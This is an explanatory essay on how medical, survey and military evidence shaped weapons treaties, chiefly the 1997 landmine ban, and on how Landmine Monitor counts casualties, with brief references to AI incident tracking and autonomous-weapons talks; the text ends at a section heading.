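# How evidence of harm has led to weapons treaties, and what AI incident tracking can learn

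## What counts as evidence of harm, and how weapons treaties are made

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, limits what armies may do, including which weapons they may use. States have written many of the rules on weapons into treaties, often after surgeons, scientists, deminers or campaigners had documented what a weapon did to people. They banned other weapons on the basis of laboratory tests or medical forecasts, before those weapons had hurt anyone on a battlefield. Some weapons with long casualty records remain legal. Researchers and governments now also record harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the history of weapons treaties is one of the few guides to how much such records can achieve.

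Limits on weapons are old. The foreword to the 2005 edition of the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), mentions the ancient Hindu Laws of Manu, which forbade poisoned and burning arrows. The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva with a special role under the Geneva Conventions. Modern bans include those on explosive bullets (1868), expanding bullets (1899), poison gas (1925) and antipersonnel mines (1997).

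### The legal tests

The rule against unnecessary suffering mainly protects soldiers. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *General Principles on the Use of Weapons*, describe it as a prohibition on weapons and methods "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and they find that it binds all states by custom, whichever treaties they have joined. Greenwood, in *The law of weaponry*, sees an early, implicit version in the Lieber Code, the instructions the Union army issued during the American Civil War.

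The word "unnecessary" is hard to interpret. Ordinary artillery shells cause terrible wounds but remain lawful because armies have a military reason to fire them. The ICRC's casebook entry *Unnecessary suffering* describes the rule as an attempt to balance humanity against military necessity, and treats weapons that inevitably kill or cause serious permanent disability as violating it. The rule is less clear for weapons between these extremes. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that teaches this law, considers its meaning unclear even after the ICRC tried to set objective criteria. Surgeons' data on wounds can therefore settle only part of the legal question, which also depends on military utility, the advantage that the weapon gives the forces using it.

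A different principle, distinction, protects civilians by requiring armies to tell them from combatants at all times. An attack that does not distinguish between them is indiscriminate. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* covers attacks that are not aimed at a specific military target, that use a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, or that use a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. ICRC (2020) adds area bombardment, in which an army treats several separate targets in a town as if they were one. The CCW's rules on mines also prohibit placing a mine where the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

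That last rule depends on what a commander could expect beforehand, which gives records of past harm much of their legal weight. One civilian death may be an accident, but once several hundred similar deaths are on record, the next one is foreseeable. The records also have to show that the weapon itself causes the harm, since a government that wants to keep it can always answer that some other army misused it. Mines were a strong case on this point because a mine laid lawfully can still kill a farmer years after the war.

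Failing a general test does not by itself take a weapon out of use, and states usually ban or restrict weapons one type at a time. ICRC (2017) distinguishes weapons that states have prohibited completely, such as chemical weapons, from those they have only restricted, such as incendiary bombs, which aircraft may not drop on military targets among concentrations of civilians. Governments are also reluctant to admit that a familiar weapon was always illegal. Maslen and Herby (1998) report that an early draft of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines described the mines as excessively injurious and indiscriminate. The drafters removed the phrase after some states objected that it made past users into lawbreakers.

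### The consensus route and the separate conference

Since 1980, the usual place to propose a new rule has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This framework treaty has general provisions in its main text and rules on particular weapons in attached protocols. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state must accept at least two of them to join.

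Any party may propose a further protocol, and if a majority of the parties (at least eighteen) agree, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference. But the conference has to adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted in 1980 without a vote. Tim Caughley of the UN's disarmament research institute pointed out on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) that neither this article nor the rules of procedure contain the word "consensus". In practice, the president of the conference checks whether any party objects, and a single objection blocks the text.

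*Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021) traces the custom of deciding by consensus to 1980, when delegates did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The UN's legal office advised in 1995 that this created no rule for the future and that a conference could choose another procedure. Rosert recommends a two-thirds majority, but the parties have kept to consensus.

Its effect was clear in November 2026, when a CCW review conference considered opening talks on a treaty about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented the 128 parties from doing so, although a campaign coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. *Russia and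 the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a supporter of a treaty, describes the final night's dispute over wording, in which Russia would not accept the verb "negotiate" and the delegates settled on "elaborate". They left open whether the result will be binding. States can also veto procedural decisions. Two years earlier, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure without limits on observers, so the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

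Consensus sometimes works. The United Nations record of the first review conference shows that delegates adopted the protocol on blinding lasers by consensus on 13 October 1995. At the same meeting they postponed a decision on mines, and the following May they agreed on tighter rules but not on a ban.

Governments that give up on the CCW can hold their own conference, as supporters of a mine ban did in 1997 and opponents of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, did in 2007 and 2008. A few committed governments circulate a draft and revise it at expert meetings, and then a host country convenes the final negotiation. At the mines conference, a government could argue for a large exception but could not block the treaty to get it, mainly because of two rules. Only states that had formally backed a declaration of the treaty's aims could vote, while the rest sat as observers, and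 a two-thirds majority could decide if consensus proved impossible.

The drawback of this route is that some major states stay out. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States remain outside the Mine Ban Treaty, according to *Anti-personnel landmines*, a chapter of an online course on arms control. Rosert gives two reasons why this matters. States comply more readily with rules they have agreed to, and reluctant governments that keep attending the same forum tend to shift their positions over time. The ICRC addressed this concern in 1997 by reminding negotiators that no major treaty in this field had won universal support at the outset, and that most states went on to respect the 1899 ban on expanding bullets even though two major powers had voted against it. Caughley makes a narrower point that is probably the most useful in practice, which is that the mere option of a vote makes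 negotiators settle on a better compromise.

The choice of route also changes whom campaigners have to persuade with their evidence. In the CCW, they must persuade even the most reluctant government, which often owns the weapon and has plans for it. At a separate conference, they need to persuade only enough governments to make the treaty worthwhile.

### From proposal to entry into force

Both routes follow the same steps in the same order. A state or group of states proposes rules. A conference receives a mandate, meaning formal instructions on what its delegates may negotiate, and the delegates work through drafts until they can adopt a final text. Governments then sign, which signals that they intend to join, and ratify, which binds them and often requires a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after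 twenty states consent to it. The Mine Ban Treaty needed forty states, with the same wait. It was adopted in 1997 and entered into force in 1999, and the cluster munitions convention was adopted in 2008 and entered into force in 2010, but neither binds states that have not joined.

A political declaration is a joint statement of commitments that is not legally binding, so it does not need ratification. Governments use one when they cannot agree on law or want something quickly. In Dublin in November 2022, for example, more than eighty states endorsed a declaration on the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities. A declaration can also be a step towards a treaty, like the statement of aims that states had to endorse to join the mines conference. In other cases it may be the final result. Rosert wrote that by 2021 a declaration looked like the most the CCW would produce on autonomous weapons.

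### Five kinds of evidence

People who argue about weapons draw on quite different sorts of material.

- Clinical and survey data: surgeons record how many of their patients lost a leg to a mine.
- Laboratory tests: researchers fire a new bullet into a block of gelatine and measure the cavity.
- Measurements of exposure: chemists look for radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in children's milk teeth, whether or not any child is ill.
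- Military assessments: officers judge whether minefields changed the outcome of past battles.
- Testimony and images: a survivor addresses the delegates, or a newspaper prints a photograph of an injured child.

Each kind of evidence has a gap. Hospital records miss people who died on the way. Tests on gelatine blocks only approximate what a weapon does to a body. Exposure measurements show that a substance reached people, but not that the dose harms them. Testimony makes an injury vivid but doesn't show how common it is.

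Military assessments are easy to overlook because they don't describe victims, but they address military utility, the half of the unnecessary-suffering test that medical data cannot. In 1996 the ICRC argued that the limited military utility of mines was "far outweighed by the appalling humanitarian consequences" of using them. According to the course chapter, campaigners also shifted the burden of proof, so that governments that wanted to keep mines had to show that mines were indispensable and did no serious humanitarian harm. This kind of shift can matter more than another thousand cases, because it determines which side loses when the evidence is incomplete.

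### Terms for counting harm

A casualty is a person killed or injured. An incident is an event that causes harm, and one incident may produce many casualties. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, which may be something other than death or injury. A near miss is an event that could plausibly have caused harm but did not, such as a plough turning up a live mine that fails to explode.

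Every count depends on a case definition, the written rule for what to include. The CCW's amended rules on mines define an antipersonnel mine as one "primarily designed" to go off when a person comes near. The 1997 negotiators removed "primarily" and agreed to count home-made devices that work like mines as mines. Two clerks in the same hospital would report different numbers of mine victims if they followed different texts. Similarly, AI incident databases use different definitions of an incident.

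Turning a count into a rate also requires a denominator, either the exposed population or the amount of use. Fifty mine injuries a year is 10 per 1,000 people in a district of 5,000 but 0.1 per 1,000 in a district of 500,000, and the two districts need very different responses. For a munition, the denominator may be the number fired. For an AI system, it may be the number of times people used it, which often only the company knows.

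Casualty recording means listing deaths, injuries or the events that caused them one by one from identified sources. Casualty estimation means inferring a total that includes unrecorded cases, for instance by capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between separate lists. The figure of about 26,000 landmine victims a year in the 1990s was an estimate.

### Whether the evidence caused the treaty

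When a weapons treaty follows evidence published by doctors or campaigners, the order of events does not prove that the evidence led to the treaty, though the story is often told that way. In the case of mines, the end of the Cold War may lie behind both. As proxy wars wound down, aid groups moved into Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, where they met the casualties and began to document them. The end of the Cold War also left smaller states freer to act against the wishes of the great powers. Some of the influence credited to the records may therefore be due to this political change.

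Organisations that already want a ban also collect evidence to support it, so a surge of reports may be more a result of a campaign's strength than a cause of it. Histories favour successes, so weapons with extensive evidence of harm but no treaty rarely get a book. Participants also wrote many of these histories. Maslen and Herby were in the ICRC's delegation to the mines negotiations, but to their credit they attribute the outcome largely to other things: political will, press attention after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, and a forceful chairman.

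Four checks, put to every weapon in the same way, help to sort this out.

Timing is the first test because it can rule out an explanation. Belgium outlawed antipersonnel mines in March 1995, about a year and a half before Canada launched the treaty talks, so nothing published after March 1995 can explain Belgium's decision.

The evidence delegates cited also matters, and it can be found in speeches, working papers and successive drafts. Preambles are poor evidence because drafters reuse old wording. For example, the CCW of 1980 and the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 contain nearly the same sentence on unnecessary suffering.

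Opponents' concessions are often more telling, because a government has no reason to concede a point it could have defended. By 1997 the United States had called for the eventual elimination of mines, and at the negotiations it asked for exceptions, notably for Korea. Where opponents argue mainly about law or procedure, more casualty data may not help. For example, Russia argued in November 2026 that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, a claim that hospital records can't refute.

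The last check is what else was happening at the time, such as a war ending, an election, a scandal, or an army no longer needing the weapon. Evidence probably mattered if it became public before governments acted, delegates used it, opponents stopped disputing it, and no other event explains the timing as well.

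## Landmines: surgeons' records, surveys and the 1997 ban

Surgeons began the published record of harm from antipersonnel mines, which was unusually full by the time states banned them. By 1991 the ICRC had surgical teams in 13 hospitals in Asia and Africa, where mine victims kept arriving with the same few patterns of injury. Doctors had written little about these injuries. In *Injuries from antipersonnel mines*, a British Medical Journal paper, Coupland and Korver (1991) reviewed the records of 757 patients admitted to two of these hospitals with mine injuries in one calendar year. They did not name the hospitals because of the ICRC's neutrality.

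### What the surgeons found

A buried mine usually blows off the foot or part of the leg of the person who steps on it, and drives earth and pieces of the foot up into what remains of the leg. The 201 patients who had stepped on a mine lost 210 feet or legs. They had an average of 4.6 operations, and three quarters needed a blood transfusion. Patients with fragment wounds, from mines that had gone off near them, had an average of 2.5 operations, and one in seven needed blood. The 41 patients who had been handling a mine when it exploded, including several children, lost 39 hands or arms.

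All these patients had mine injuries, but a comparison with other weapons helps in applying the rule against unnecessary suffering. *Assistance for Victims of Anti-personnel Mines* (Coupland, 1997) later made that comparison using the records of war wounded in ICRC hospitals.

| Cause of wound | Days in hospital | Operations per patient | Units of blood per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 18.1 | 1.9 | 50 |
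| Fragments | 13.7 | 2.1 | 50 |
| Buried mine | 32.3 | 4.0 | 320 |

Most of that blood came from the patients' friends and relatives or from people living nearby, so a few mine victims could use up a small hospital's supply.

These records could not show how common the injuries were. Only six of the 757 patients died in hospital. Coupland and Korver took this as a sign that the worst cases never arrived, since most patients had taken six hours or more to get there. People with light wounds may have stayed away too. Coupland and Russbach (1994), in *Victims of Antipersonnel Mines*, estimated that ICRC hospitals probably saw fewer than one in ten Afghan mine victims. But the absence of these patients does little to weaken the finding about what a buried mine does to a leg, because surgeons can establish that from the people who do arrive.

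The civilian share was harder to establish. Coupland and Korver counted women, boys under 16 and men over 50 as non-combatants, who made up 30 per cent of the mine patients in one hospital and 13 per cent in the other. This definition treats every man between those ages, including farmers, as a possible soldier. Coupland and Russbach applied it to 3,264 mine patients and classed 32 per cent as non-combatants. The hospital data therefore supported the charge of excessive injury better than the charge of indiscriminate effect, which had to be investigated through surveys in the villages.

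### Cambodia, and the trade in mines

In spring 1991 Asia Watch (part of Human Rights Watch) and the American group Physicians for Human Rights sent a team to Cambodia to interview soldiers, doctors, relief workers and mine victims. James Cobey, the team's orthopaedic surgeon and epidemiologist, described his work there in *Our Work Isn't Finished Yet*, an interview that Physicians for Human Rights published twenty years after the treaty. The trip's organiser wanted testimony, but Cobey wanted numbers, so he read roughly two years of surgical logbooks in government, charity and Red Cross hospitals. He then estimated how many hospitals the country had and compared the result with the population. He concluded that one Cambodian in 236 had stepped on a mine and reached a hospital.

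Physicians for Human Rights' *Cambodia*, a summary of the group's work there, puts the number of amputees at about 35,000. Cambodia then had about 8.5 million people, and one in 236 of them is 36,000, so the two figures probably come from the same estimate. That estimate is rough because it depends on a guess about hospitals the team did not visit. It also leaves out people killed by mines, who were almost as numerous as the maimed in 1990, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia*, a review of events in 1991.

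The two organisations published their findings that September as Human Rights Watch's *The Coward's War* (1991). They argued that the CCW's 1980 protocol on mines had failed to protect civilians, and they called for a complete ban. They gave copies to Cambodian leaders who were in New York for the UN General Assembly. By Human Rights Watch's own account, this led Prince Sihanouk to change the prepared text of his 26 September speech to call for a worldwide ban. A changed speech is easier to check than most claims of influence.

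Seeing the victims could be as persuasive as reading about them. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that French president François Mitterrand was so moved by the amputees he saw on a visit to Cambodia in February 1993 that he called for a European ban on trade in mines. France later proposed the CCW review conference at which governments first negotiated over a ban.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines: A Deadly Legacy* (1993), also produced with Physicians for Human Rights, traced who made and sold mines, which hospitals could not document. It drew on classified US government papers obtained through the Freedom of Information Act. It named China, the former Soviet Union and Italy as the leading exporters, and included case studies of seven affected countries. Campaigners could now tell several governments that mines in Cambodian fields had come from their own factories.

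### The survey of 32,904 households

The best evidence of how mines affected civilian life came from *Social cost of land mines in four countries* (Andersson, Palha da Sousa and Paredes, 1995). Between May 1994 and March 1995, survey teams used the same questionnaire to interview 32,904 households, with 174,489 members, in 206 communities in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique. They asked who had encountered a mine, what that person was doing at the time, what the treatment had cost, how much land the family had stopped using, and whether it had enough to eat. Groups of survivors in each place discussed the answers.

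The teams recorded 2,100 victims, in about 6 per cent of households. A third had died in the blast, while the death rate in the two ICRC hospitals was under 1 per cent. Most of the difference comes from people who died before reaching a surgeon. Outside Bosnia, where more than half the incidents involved military activity, people mostly encountered mines while farming, herding or walking between villages. Men aged 15 to 64 were at the highest risk, largely because of their work. One victim in ten was under 15, and Afghanistan had the highest proportion of child victims because children there worked as herders.

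Andersson and colleagues also measured economic harm, which casualty lists leave out. Without mines, the families could have farmed 135 per cent more land in the Cambodian communities, 88 to 200 per cent more in different parts of Afghanistan, 11 per cent more in Bosnia and 3.6 per cent more in Mozambique. They had lost more than 54,000 animals, worth nearly $200 per household at local prices. In Cambodia, 61 per cent of victims had gone into debt to pay for treatment, as had 84 per cent of victims among settled Afghans and refugees.

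Households with a victim had more trouble finding food. The paper's summary describes them as 40 per cent "more likely" to have difficulty, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 1.4 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 1.6). Odds ratios overstate the difference in risk when the outcome is common, and outside Bosnia most families in the survey were short of food. The finding that these households had more trouble is sound, but the increase in risk is probably smaller than 40 per cent.

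The survey had other limits. The teams could not draw a proper national sample in any of the countries, and in Afghanistan they went only to provinces they could reach. In eastern Bosnia, soldiers or militia held one team for three days and expelled the community it was surveying. The researchers noted that families hoping for aid may have exaggerated. They also asked about all types of landmine, including those the eventual treaty does not cover. In Mozambique each blast killed 1.45 people on average, which suggests that some of the mines were large ones meant for vehicles, a type outside the treaty. The funders included the ICRC and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, which was coordinating the campaign for a ban. These limits don't cast doubt on the main findings, since few people would expect minefields to leave farming untouched, but the percentages for land are best read as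 orders of magnitude.

### Two global figures

By the mid-1990s the ICRC estimated that mines killed or injured 24,000 people a year worldwide. Giannou (1997), a doctor and the medical coordinator of the ICRC's campaign for a ban, described the basis for this figure in *Antipersonnel landmines*. The ICRC had collected statistics from hospitals and limb-fitting workshops in several countries, added internal reports, and extrapolated from published surveys. Workshop records show how many people came for an artificial leg, and household surveys can suggest how many others died or never came. Giannou named the sources but did not show the calculation, so nobody could reproduce the total from his article. He believed that the figure was conservative, and he added that the ICRC did not know the true number.

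The ICRC also registered individual mine casualties, listing 9,384 in more than 40 countries between January 1995 and November 1996, according to Coupland. That is about 5,000 a year, a fifth of the estimate. Coupland was sure that the register held only a small minority of cases, which is plausible for countries where war had closed most hospitals. Still, four fifths of the estimated global total was inferred rather than recorded. Later monitors have compiled much fuller lists, using methods described in the next section.

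The other famous number was how many mines were in the ground. *Toward a global ban on landmines* (1995), an article in the ICRC's journal, cites sources for a range of 100 to 200 million, including Patrick Blagden, then the UN's chief demining expert. Andersson and colleagues repeated a figure of 110 million, and The Irish Times' *Oslo conference adopts draft treaty on landmines without US approval* put it at more than 115 million in September 1997. The US State Department had meanwhile lowered its estimate to about 84 million. Nobody had counted the mines. The UN also projected that clearing them would take 1,100 years and cost $33 billion, but it probably calculated both figures from the 110 million estimate, so they weren't separate evidence. Removing 110 million mines at $300 each would cost exactly $33 billion, and removing 100,000 a year would take exactly 1,100 years.

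Giannou called the claim of over 100 million mines a fiction. He also called the claim that most victims are civilians a fiction, saying it was true after wars but not during most of them. He argued that the number of mines did not matter, because a square kilometre of Angola with ten mines in it is as useless to a farmer as one with ten million.

He published this on 29 November 1997, days before governments met in Ottawa to sign the treaty, so it could not have changed anyone's vote. It probably would not have done so a year earlier either. The case for a ban rested on what a buried mine does to a body and on the fact that it explodes under whoever steps on it, years after the war. Neither depends on whether the annual toll is 24,000 or 10,000. The objections governments raised in the final negotiations concerned Korea, anti-tank weapons and timing, and a better count would not have answered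 them.

The weak numbers did more damage to the clearance effort than to the campaign for a ban. A government with a fixed sum to spend on clearance has to know which villages have mined wells and roads, and a global total doesn't show that. Giannou wrote that money may be available for a country, but nobody can invest it well without priorities. He wanted agencies to pool standardised reports, district by district. A projected 1,100 years of work could also have persuaded donors that the job was hopeless. A campaign for a ban can rely on an estimate of the right order of magnitude, provided that the harm to each victim is beyond dispute, but the people who have to repair the harm need more detailed data.

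### An epidemic, and a soldier's boot

Doctors compared mines to a disease. Coupland and Russbach wrote of a worldwide epidemic of injuries, and Giannou of a pandemic. Doctors try to prevent epidemics as well as treat the victims, so the comparison pointed to prevention, and Coupland listed a ban, mine clearance and safety lessons as forms of it. The comparison also gave medical associations a reason to take a position on a weapon. Cobey lectured to them, and Physicians for Human Rights recruited the American Medical Association and dozens of others. The comparison is loose, because mines do not spread from person to person and people decide to lay them. Coupland pointed out that the first step against an epidemic is accurate data, of which he had little.

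Human rights groups preferred to make their case with an image of mines that cannot tell "the boot of a soldier" from "the footfall of a child", as the publisher's summary of the 1993 report in Human Rights Watch's *Arms* list puts it. This expresses the legal principle of distinction in plain language. The same report called mines weapons of mass destruction in slow motion, a phrase that evoked the horror of poison gas. The campaign made this comparison deliberately. *Toward a global ban on landmines* records that at a meeting in London in May 1993, Aryeh Neier of the Soros Foundation advised the coalition to stigmatise mines as the world had stigmatised chemical and biological weapons.

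*Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, a later medical paper, describes Coupland and Korver's account of the wounds as an important basis of the campaign to ban landmines. That seems right, although few ministers probably read their account. Campaigners with a photograph of an amputee could use it to show that the weapon normally caused such injuries.

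### Did armies need them?

In January 1994 the ICRC invited military experts from several countries to discuss what mines were for. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996) reports that they unanimously considered the mine a legitimate weapon and knew of no viable alternative. They did not dispute the suffering mines caused, but attributed it to irregular forces and said their own armies laid mines responsibly. Opponents of a ban thus conceded the humanitarian facts early, and the argument moved to whether armies needed the weapon.

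The ICRC called for a total ban a month later, and when the CCW negotiations stalled over military objections, it commissioned a study of them. Blagden, a demining expert and retired British brigadier, wrote most of the text. Using only published sources, he compared what armies expected of antipersonnel mines with what had happened in 26 conflicts since 1940. He found no conflict in which the mines had played a major role in the outcome. Armies had seldom marked and mapped their minefields as their own doctrine required. A minefield also needs constant watching and covering fire to stop anyone, and it ties down the side that laid it. Infantry had sometimes walked through minefields and accepted the losses. In February 1996 a group of serving and retired officers met in Geneva and unanimously agreed on the conclusions. By August 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed them.

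The study has several weaknesses. The ICRC had already called for a ban two years before the study appeared, and it chose the officers, who signed in a personal capacity. Blagden had no access to classified records. Above all, the test was severe, because hardly any single weapon decides a war. An officer who wants mines in front of his position hopes for a few hours' delay, which a history of whole conflicts may not show. *The Biden Administration Is Wrong to Abandon Anti-Personnel Landmines*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, cites studies by the US National Research Council and NATO which concluded that the mines did provide crucial tactical capabilities. The Geneva group itself admitted that hardly anyone had studied what antipersonnel mines add to a field of anti-tank mines, the question that matters most to a planner.

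The study nonetheless had support among soldiers. James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded in Korea and designed the defence of Seoul, thought the mines there were little more than a nuisance, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *World Corners US on Land Mine Pact*. Human Rights Watch found complaints about mines in US Army records and military journals going back to 1954. In Nairobi in 2004, ten officers from eight countries, including the United States and Ukraine, reviewed the study for the ICRC and reaffirmed it. Blagden observed that states at the CCW talks had mostly not found it necessary to back their claims of military value with facts. The 1996 study did not prove that mines are useless, but it gave those states a published argument to answer.

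### From Geneva to Ottawa

The CCW review conference closed on 3 May 1996 with tighter rules but no ban, although more than 40 states by then wanted one. Canada announced that it would invite those states to a meeting later that year. Fifty governments took part in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October, and another 24 observed. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them all to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Maslen and Herby say this surprised the governments present.

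Austria circulated a draft within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly voted by 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban. Officials from 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997, and 121 countries sent delegates to Bonn in April to consider how to verify compliance. Some states wanted inspections like those in arms control treaties. The ICRC argued that a clear prohibition mattered more and that disagreement over verification should not delay it. In Brussels in June, 97 of the 156 states present signed the declaration of aims that gave them a vote at the final conference, which opened in Oslo on 1 September.

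The United States joined the talks late, in August, and asked for several changes. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea, where it commands a UN force under the armistice, to keep certain anti-tank systems that contain antipersonnel mines, and to have the right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked. When the Korean exception failed, the American delegates asked for a nine-year delay in applying some of the rules, the Arms Control Association reported, but the conference refused that too. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the American demands, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. But the Americans needed far more support under the two-thirds rule, and they left the talks rather than force a vote they were going to lose. The conference adopted the text on 18 September, ahead of schedule. President Clinton said that he could not "in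 good conscience" sign it, because of America's responsibilities for security around the world. In December, 121 other governments signed it.

The rejection of some smaller proposals mattered later. One state proposed letting governments use mines temporarily "under exceptional circumstances", but the others rejected this because it would have undermined the whole treaty. Several delegations tried and failed to allow reservations in wartime. The negotiators did let states withdraw on six months' notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over.

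### What else could explain the treaty

Delegates had much the same medical evidence in May 1996, when they agreed on tighter rules, as in September 1997, when they agreed on a ban. Procedure explains much of the difference, because by 1997 reluctant states could no longer block the result. In July 1995 Cyrus Vance, head of the American delegation to a UN meeting on mine clearance, had called an outright ban impossible because most countries did not want one, which may have been true at the time. Canada's deadline gave governments that were mildly in favour a reason to decide, and without it many of them might still have been waiting for the CCW.

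Diana, Princess of Wales, probably had less influence on the treaty than popular memory suggests. She died on 31 August 1997, the day before the Oslo conference opened. By then the 97 states had signed the Brussels declaration, the third Austrian draft was under discussion, and Britain had announced its own ban in May, fulfilling a long-standing Labour Party pledge. Her death brought media attention to Oslo and may have made it more embarrassing to argue for exceptions. Her earlier visits to mine victims may have had more influence. The Mail & Guardian reported Maslen's view that people had previously talked about the military and security side of mines, and that Diana had focused attention on the humanitarian side.

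The end of the Cold War also gave the UN a direct interest in the problem, because peacekeepers and returning refugees now had to cross minefields. Coupland counted 60 peacekeepers killed and 203 injured. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign to ban landmines, said the campaign became more widely visible when mines began to hinder UN operations.

The campaign's effect is hard to separate from that of the evidence, since Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights helped found the campaign and also produced much of the documentation. The order of publication helps a little. The clinical paper and the Cambodian report came out in 1991, before any government had banned the weapon. Officials including Sihanouk and UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali took up the cause in the following years, and Boutros-Ghali called for a total ban in May 1994. The household survey and the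 military study appeared after Belgium's law of March 1995, so they cannot have started the movement, though they may have helped to persuade later states. The most likely explanation is that the medical evidence created a group of willing governments, and the Canadian initiative led that group to a treaty. Neither the evidence nor the initiative could have done much alone. But the evidence did not persuade the governments that believed they needed mines, and that limit became important again in 2025.

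### The withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland followed in July and Poland in August. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine could not leave because a clause in the 1997 treaty keeps states bound while they are at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and its central commitment is that member states will never use the mines "under any circumstances". The ICRC, among others, does not accept that a state may suspend such a treaty during the kind of emergency it was written for.

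*Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (Tollefsen and Evans, 2025) notes that the departing governments cited national security and military necessity. Their estimate of the mines' military utility had changed, but they did not claim that mines had become less cruel or that the casualty figures were wrong. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European militaries saw deep Russian minefields slow the Ukrainian counter-offensive of 2023. Those fields mixed anti-tank and antipersonnel mines, so they did not show how much the antipersonnel mines had contributed. But they were a recent and vivid example of mines working, and the ICRC's study of 26 earlier conflicts could not include them. Finland and Poland had also never been enthusiastic members, and in 2012 they were the last two European Union states to join.

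The ICRC's reply was also mainly about military usefulness. Tollefsen and Evans, who work on weapon contamination and arms for the ICRC, argue that new technology and the way armies now fight have made antipersonnel mines much less relevant. ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines* (2025), published in March of that year, when the treaty had 164 parties, restated the 1996 conclusion that the humanitarian cost far outweighs a limited military benefit. This is a reasonable answer, but a government that fears invasion will give a small benefit more weight than it did in 1997, and hospital data can't show how likely an invasion is. The governments could also say that they would map their minefields and clear them afterwards. The officers of 1996 had accepted that armies sometimes did this, in short wars between disciplined forces on fairly static fronts. But they found few examples, and the war in Ukraine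 has been long and hard to map.

Casualties are still being recorded. In November 2026 the trade site Counter-IED Report published a toll of at least 6,929 people killed or injured, under a headline about new use and production undermining the treaty. Five states have left the treaty, and well over 150 remain. Each of the five had to give public notice and wait six months, which gave the ICRC and others time to contest the decision.

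## How war casualties are counted

The toll of 6,929 for 2025 comes from Landmine Monitor, a yearly report that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines launched in June 1998, six months after governments signed the treaty. The campaign wants to abolish the weapon whose victims it counts, and governments that have joined the treaty help fund the work. But sceptics can check the count because, according to the campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the researchers rely on public information and ask governments and others to send corrections.

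### Landmine Monitor's method

Landmine Monitor's researchers collect records from national mine action centres, UN agencies, clearance teams and charities, and search the news (Landmine Monitor, 2017), rather than reporting from war zones. The available records vary widely by country. Landmine Monitor (2009), which explains the method most fully, identified casualties in 75 countries and territories in 2008. Twenty-eight had no formal register, so the researchers relied mainly on news reports. The other 47 had registers, but the researchers considered only those of Cambodia, Jordan, Kosovo and Tajikistan complete. From hospitals, charities and the press, they added 955 people whom the official registers had missed, 18 per cent of the world total that year.

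The Monitor counts people killed or injured by a device that exploded because a person or vehicle touched it or came near. This includes home-made mines, anti-vehicle mines, and shells and bombs that failed to explode when fired or dropped. It excludes bombs set off by remote control, people hurt while making a device, and reports that give only a rough number of victims. In 2008 the researchers applied a stricter rule to Iraq and India, where they had trouble verifying reports, and counted casualties from a home-made device only if a hand or foot had set it off.

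This definition is wider than the Mine Ban Treaty, as the breakdown of the 6,279 casualties in 2024 makes clear.

| Device | Casualties in 2024 | Does the Mine Ban Treaty ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory-made antipersonnel mine | 1,540 | Yes |
| Improvised mine | 2,077 | In most cases |
| Anti-vehicle mine | 157 | No |
| Mine of unspecified type | 761 | Unclear |
| Unexploded bomblet from a cluster munition | 58 | No, but the cluster munitions convention does |
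| Other unexploded or abandoned ordnance | 1,431 | No |
| Mine or ordnance, type unknown | 255 | Unclear |

Factory-made antipersonnel mines and improvised mines together account for about 3,600 casualties, or 58 per cent of the total. Campaigners who quote the full total as the toll of banned mines overstate it, although banned mines probably caused some of the 761 casualties in the "unspecified" row too. Landmine Monitor (2022) points out that this row exists largely because journalists call almost any buried explosive a landmine.

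Removing duplicates takes more judgement. One explosion may appear in a newspaper, a clinic's register and a clearance agency's database, each with a slightly different date or number of injured. A recorder compares the place, day, device and victims to decide whether the entries describe one event. Names help most, but many sources don't give them. The 2009 edition reported that agencies in the same country often kept overlapping and contradictory databases.

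When a detail is missing, the researchers record it as unknown and calculate percentages only from the cases where they know it. They reported that children made up 46 per cent of civilian casualties in 2024, counting only people of known age. They had no age for 2,208 casualties. The 1,701 people recorded as children were 32 per cent of all 5,385 recorded civilian casualties. The true figure probably lies between the two percentages, because a journalist is more likely to mention a victim's age when the victim is a child.

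### Why the totals are minimums

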